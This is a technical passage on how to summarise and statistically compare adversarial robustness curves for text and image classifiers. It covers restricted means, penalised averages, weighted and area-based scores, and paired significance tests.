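C looks more robust with a cap of five, the two tie at eight, and B looks more robust at ten. All three results are correct. The difference between two restricted means is the signed area between the curves, and, as *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* notes for survival curves, it can change sign if they cross before the cut-off. A tester who has seen the curves could therefore choose the winner by choosing the cap. *Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost* says that researchers should fix the cut-off in advance and for clinical reasons. For text, the cap would be based on what the attacker can do and how many edits can be made without changing the text's true label.

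Crossing curves are common among image classifiers. Risse and colleagues compared four methods of training a classifier to be robust, using the error rate at three sizes of pixel change:

| Training method | Small change (1/255) | Medium change (4/255) | Large change (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Large margins and adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
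| Large margins for several distance measures | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest perturbation size, third at the next and last at the largest. Risse and colleagues also prove that the curves can cross in any pattern. For any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no sizes in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that the first does better at every size on one list and the second does better at every size on the other.

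Scionis and colleagues found the same instability on a larger scale. They ranked 20 defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. As they raised the limit on the overall size of the change to an image, 17 of the 20 moved at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, all ten defences moved at least two places as they raised the limit on the change to any one pixel value.

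Some of these changes in rank mean little. At the standard budget, five of the CIFAR-10 defences had accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a change of under two points could move one of them by four places. With 1,000 test images, differences that small may be due to chance. The number of places a defence moves is therefore weaker evidence than two curves that cross and are clearly separated on both sides of the crossing.

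If one curve is never above the other, the choice of cap can't reverse the ranking. A short search may be enough to reject a new classifier, because a longer search can't improve its results. Scionis and colleagues give an example with images. If a candidate does worse after 4,000 queries per image than an established defence does after 12,000, the tester can drop it and skip the other 8,000 queries. But a candidate that looks better after 4,000 queries may lose its lead by 12,000.

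### Penalties, medians and single points

Other summaries also keep the failures, but they don't always agree with the restricted mean:

| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted mean, cap of ten | 5.33 | 7.33 | 6.00 |
| Average with failures counted at 20 | 7.00 | 14.00 | 6.00 |
| Median edits to flip | 5 | more than 10 | 6 |
| M(3) | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| M(5) | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| M(10) | 85% | 40% | 100% |

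The second row is a penalised average, which counts each failure as a multiple of the cap. *ParamILS* (2014), which describes a program for tuning other programs' settings, averages running times this way, with any multiplier of at least 1. A multiplier of 1 gives the restricted mean, which does little to separate failures from late flips. A larger multiplier separates them better.

The multiplier can decide the ranking. A has a lower restricted mean than C, but it also has three failures and C has none, so A ranks as more robust with any multiplier above 1.4. The data can't determine which multiplier is right, and Graham and colleagues call the choice arbitrary. They also point out that a penalised average can fall as the cap rises, because fewer runs then incur the penalty. With a multiplier of ten, A's average falls from 23.9 at a cap of five to 20.3 at a cap of ten, whereas the restricted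 mean can't fall as the cap rises.

*Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) tests whether the multiplier matters in its own results. The study compares three approaches to learning models of timed systems, on 240 problems with a limit of 300 seconds each. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures:

| Approach | Solved | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 10 | Mean over solved problems |
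|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOT | 89 | 196 s | 385 s | 1,895 s | 19.6 s |
| TCT | 175 | 96 s | 178 s | 828 s | 20.8 s |
| CL | 213 | 54 s | 88 s | 358 s | 23.3 s |

The three approaches rank in the same order under all three multipliers, and any larger multiplier would preserve that order. Raising the multiplier adds time in proportion to the number of unsolved problems, so it widens the lead of an approach that already has a lower average and fewer failures. The mean over solved problems reverses this order, just as the mean over successes does for A and B.

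The median edits to flip is the smallest budget at which the attack has flipped at least half of the attacked texts. For A it is five. For B, the attack flipped only a third of the texts, so the report should give the median as "more than 10" instead of leaving it blank. The median needs no penalty, and raising the cap doesn't change it once half of the texts have flipped.

The median doesn't show how many edits the harder half of the texts can withstand. A's median would still be five if its eight hardest texts all flipped at six edits or if none of them ever flipped, but its restricted mean would be 4.33 or 6.11, respectively. Median running times have the same problem. In preliminary experiments for ParamILS, settings tuned for the lowest median time ran out of time on a large share of the problems, though always under half. Settings tuned for the mean did better overall, and their medians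 were still competitive.

Single points such as M(3) are the easiest numbers to explain and the best choice when the attacker's limit is known, but each leaves out the rest of the curve. For example, M(5) does not show that C will fail on every text when one more edit is allowed. A tester who reports a few points should choose the budgets before seeing the curves.

### RobTest's weighted score

Another approach is to measure robust accuracy at several budgets and take a weighted average. Chen and colleagues do this in RobTest, the toolkit that also supplied the human judgements of edited texts. The calculation starts at the heaviest level of editing, where the running score V equals the robust accuracy. At each lighter level,

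new V = β × old V + (1 − β) × robust accuracy at this level

Chen and colleagues set β to 0.5. Their worst-case results for RoBERTa on film-review sentences, with typing errors by a malicious user, make it possible to check the calculation:

| Characters changed | Robust accuracy | Running score | Weight in the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.8% | 5.8 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 7.3% | 6.6 | 1.6% |
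| 40% | 11.8% | 9.2 | 3.1% |
| 30% | 18.8% | 14.0 | 6.3% |
| 20% | 29.7% | 21.8 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 45.0% | 33.4 | 25% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 49.9 | 50% |

The published score is 49.8, and the difference is due to rounding. The score excludes the accuracy on unedited sentences, 95.3%. Including it as one more level would raise the score to 72.6.

The lightest level gets half of the weight in the score. This fits the purpose of the weights, since lightly edited texts are more likely to keep their labels. But the weights depend on which levels the tester measures. Adding a level at 1% of characters would give that level half of the weight and halve the weight of every other level.

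The study's advice on choosing β contradicts its formula. It says that a smaller β puts more emphasis on heavily edited texts, which it describes as essential when the stakes are high. But the formula gives the lightest level a weight of 1 − β, so a smaller β puts less emphasis on heavy editing. With the figures above, the score is 64.0 for a β of 0.1 and 18.7 for a β of 0.9. A developer of a high-stakes system who followed the advice would get the more flattering score.

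Chen and colleagues also suggest using the human validity judgements as weights in future versions. Weighting each level by the share of its typing-error samples that annotators accepted gives an average of 50.1 over the 5%, 10%, 30% and 50% levels, close to the published score. Unlike β, these weights are based on measurements, and they wouldn't shift much if the tester added a level.

Weighting can't correct for a weak attack. These results come from an attack that targets the words that most influence the prediction. When RobTest inserted typing errors without regard to influence, RoBERTa's robust accuracy at 5% was only 35.5%, and the final score was 21.4. Chen and colleagues think the first attack is weaker because it changes only certain words, which narrows the search. The worst case over both attacks can't score above 21.4.

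### The weights inside an area

The area under a curve gives every budget the same weight, which is still a choice of weights. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, make this choice explicit by treating robustness as the expected performance of a classifier when the size of the perturbation is random. In these terms, a plain area assumes that all sizes in the range are equally likely.

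The restricted mean divided by the cap is likewise the chance that a text withstands an attacker whose budget is equally likely to be any whole number from zero to nine. This chance is 53% for A and 73% for B. If real attackers never make more than three edits, A and B are equally robust, however the attackers' budgets are distributed within that range. If most attackers make nine, the gap between A and B is wider than the difference between these percentages.

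McCoppin and colleagues' own score sets performance to zero wherever it falls below a minimum, on the grounds that nobody would use such a classifier. For tasks with two labels, they suggest a default minimum of 75% accuracy. If this minimum is applied to robust accuracy, only budgets of zero and one count for A and B, so each scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. With a minimum of 50%, A scores 3.5 and B scores 6.6. The minimum makes the score depend somewhat less on the range of budgets, but the choice of minimum matters just as much.

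In one of the study's experiments on CIFAR-10, setting a minimum accuracy of 70% changed which training method scored higher. With that minimum, an image classifier trained against small perturbations scored higher than one trained against larger perturbations. Training against larger perturbations raised accuracy mostly where it was already below 70%, and lowered it where it was above. McCoppin and colleagues note that an older score, the area between the accuracy curve and the level of random guessing, would have counted this tradeoff as an improvement.

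Area scores can rank attacks as well as classifiers. Cinà and colleagues compare each attack with the attack frontier, the best result that any attack in the pool found for each input. Scionis and colleagues call this score the Attack Optimality Index:

index = (clean accuracy × range − area for the attack) / (clean accuracy × range − area for the frontier)

The index uses areas under the robust accuracy curve, over a range that ends where the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 100%, and one that never succeeds scores 0%. Scionis and colleagues' version of the formula is the better one to implement because it uses clean accuracy. Cinà and colleagues' text also refers to clean accuracy, but their printed formula uses the accuracy at the right end of the range.

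In the invented test with greedy search and beam search, the frontier never reaches zero, so the range has to end at the cap of four edits. The areas are 2.8 for greedy search and 2.5 for the frontier, which gives greedy search an index of (3.6 − 2.8)/(3.6 − 2.5), or 73%. Beam search scores 100%, although it missed a flip that greedy search found. That flip took four edits, so at this cap it counts as a failure in the area.

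Small differences in the index can matter. On one ImageNet defence, AutoAttack scored 93.7% and Scionis and colleagues' combination of attacks scored 98.4%. At the standard budget, the defence's accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination.

For classifiers, Scionis and colleagues define a Defense Optimality Index. They build a defence frontier by taking, for each input, the result of whichever classifier withstands the largest change. A classifier's index is its own area divided by the frontier's. If each of the six texts that flip for both A and B takes the same number of edits to flip either classifier, B is the frontier for the pair and scores 100%, while A scores 4.8/6.6, or 73%. Adding a classifier with the same clean error that never flips would lower B's score to 73% and A's to 53%. The scores therefore depend on which classifiers are included, as Scionis and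 colleagues acknowledge.

Scionis and colleagues present the index as a ranking that doesn't require choosing a budget. For images, this is mostly true of the range, because every curve eventually reaches zero and the area can cover all of it. Text curves that level off above zero have no such endpoint, so someone must still choose a maximum budget. In both cases, the index gives equal weight to every unit of perturbation, even at large sizes that few attackers would use. The researchers acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a defence is stronger against small or large changes.

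The index also depends on how the tester measures a change. One defence ranked first on CIFAR-10 when the limit applied to the largest change in any pixel value, but 16th of 20 when the limit applied to the overall size of the change. For text, an area computed over the number of words replaced could rank classifiers differently from one computed over character edits or the percentage of words replaced.

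### Testing two classifiers on the same texts

The gap between A and B comes from only 20 texts, so it could be partly luck. Because both classifiers labelled the same texts, a tester can compare them text by text. At a budget of ten edits, the results are:

| | B wrong | B right |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 8 texts | 9 texts |
| A right | 0 texts | 3 texts |

The exact McNemar test uses only the nine texts that exactly one classifier gets right, because the other 11 don't help to separate the classifiers. If A and B were equally robust, each of the nine would be as likely to be misclassified by A as by B. The chance that the same classifier would get all nine wrong is 2 × (1/2)^9, or about 0.004, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

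Two published error rates aren't enough to run this test. A is wrong on 17 texts and B on eight, but the same totals could arise if 12 texts went wrong only for A and three only for B, which would give a p-value of 0.035. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives 0.008 in both cases.

The result also depends on the budget. If the six shared flips take the same edits for both classifiers, the number of texts that are wrong only for A grows like this:

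| Edit budget | Wrong only for A | Wrong only for B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | no test possible |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 9 or 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |

At five edits, a gap of 20 percentage points isn't statistically significant, because it comes from four texts. A tester who runs the test at all ten budgets and reports the smallest p-value has ten chances to find a significant difference by chance alone. Choosing one budget beforehand or requiring a p-value below 0.05/10 corrects for this. Only the last row of the table meets that threshold.

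Restricted means can also be compared text by text. B's restricted mean is 2.0 edits higher than A's, and the standard error of that difference is 0.56 edits under the same assumption about the shared flips. The formula for clinical trials treats the two groups as independent, because each patient usually receives only one treatment. For A and B, that formula would give a standard error of 1.18 edits and a 95% interval that includes zero. The paired standard error is smaller because pairing removes the variation that comes from some texts being easy to flip for both classifiers.

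A paired bootstrap extends this to the whole curve. Each resample keeps both classifiers' results for every text drawn, and the tester subtracts one curve from the other. At ten edits, A's misclassification rate is 45 points higher than B's, with a 95% interval from 25 to 65 points.

Up to three edits, the interval has zero width because A and B have the same result on every text in every draw. They may still differ in their robustness to light editing, since finding no disagreements in 20 texts is consistent with disagreement on up to 14% of texts from the same source.

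If the two classifiers have different clean error rates, the tester has to choose which texts to use. Testing on all the texts compares misclassification rates, while testing only on those that both classifiers initially got right compares resistance to the attack.

When curves cross, even clear differences at individual budgets don't establish an overall winner. At five edits, B alone misclassifies six texts, which favours C (p = 0.03), but at six edits C alone misclassifies 12, which favours B (p = 0.0005). A test of the restricted means at a cap of eight would find a difference of exactly zero, although the curves are 60 points apart at six edits.
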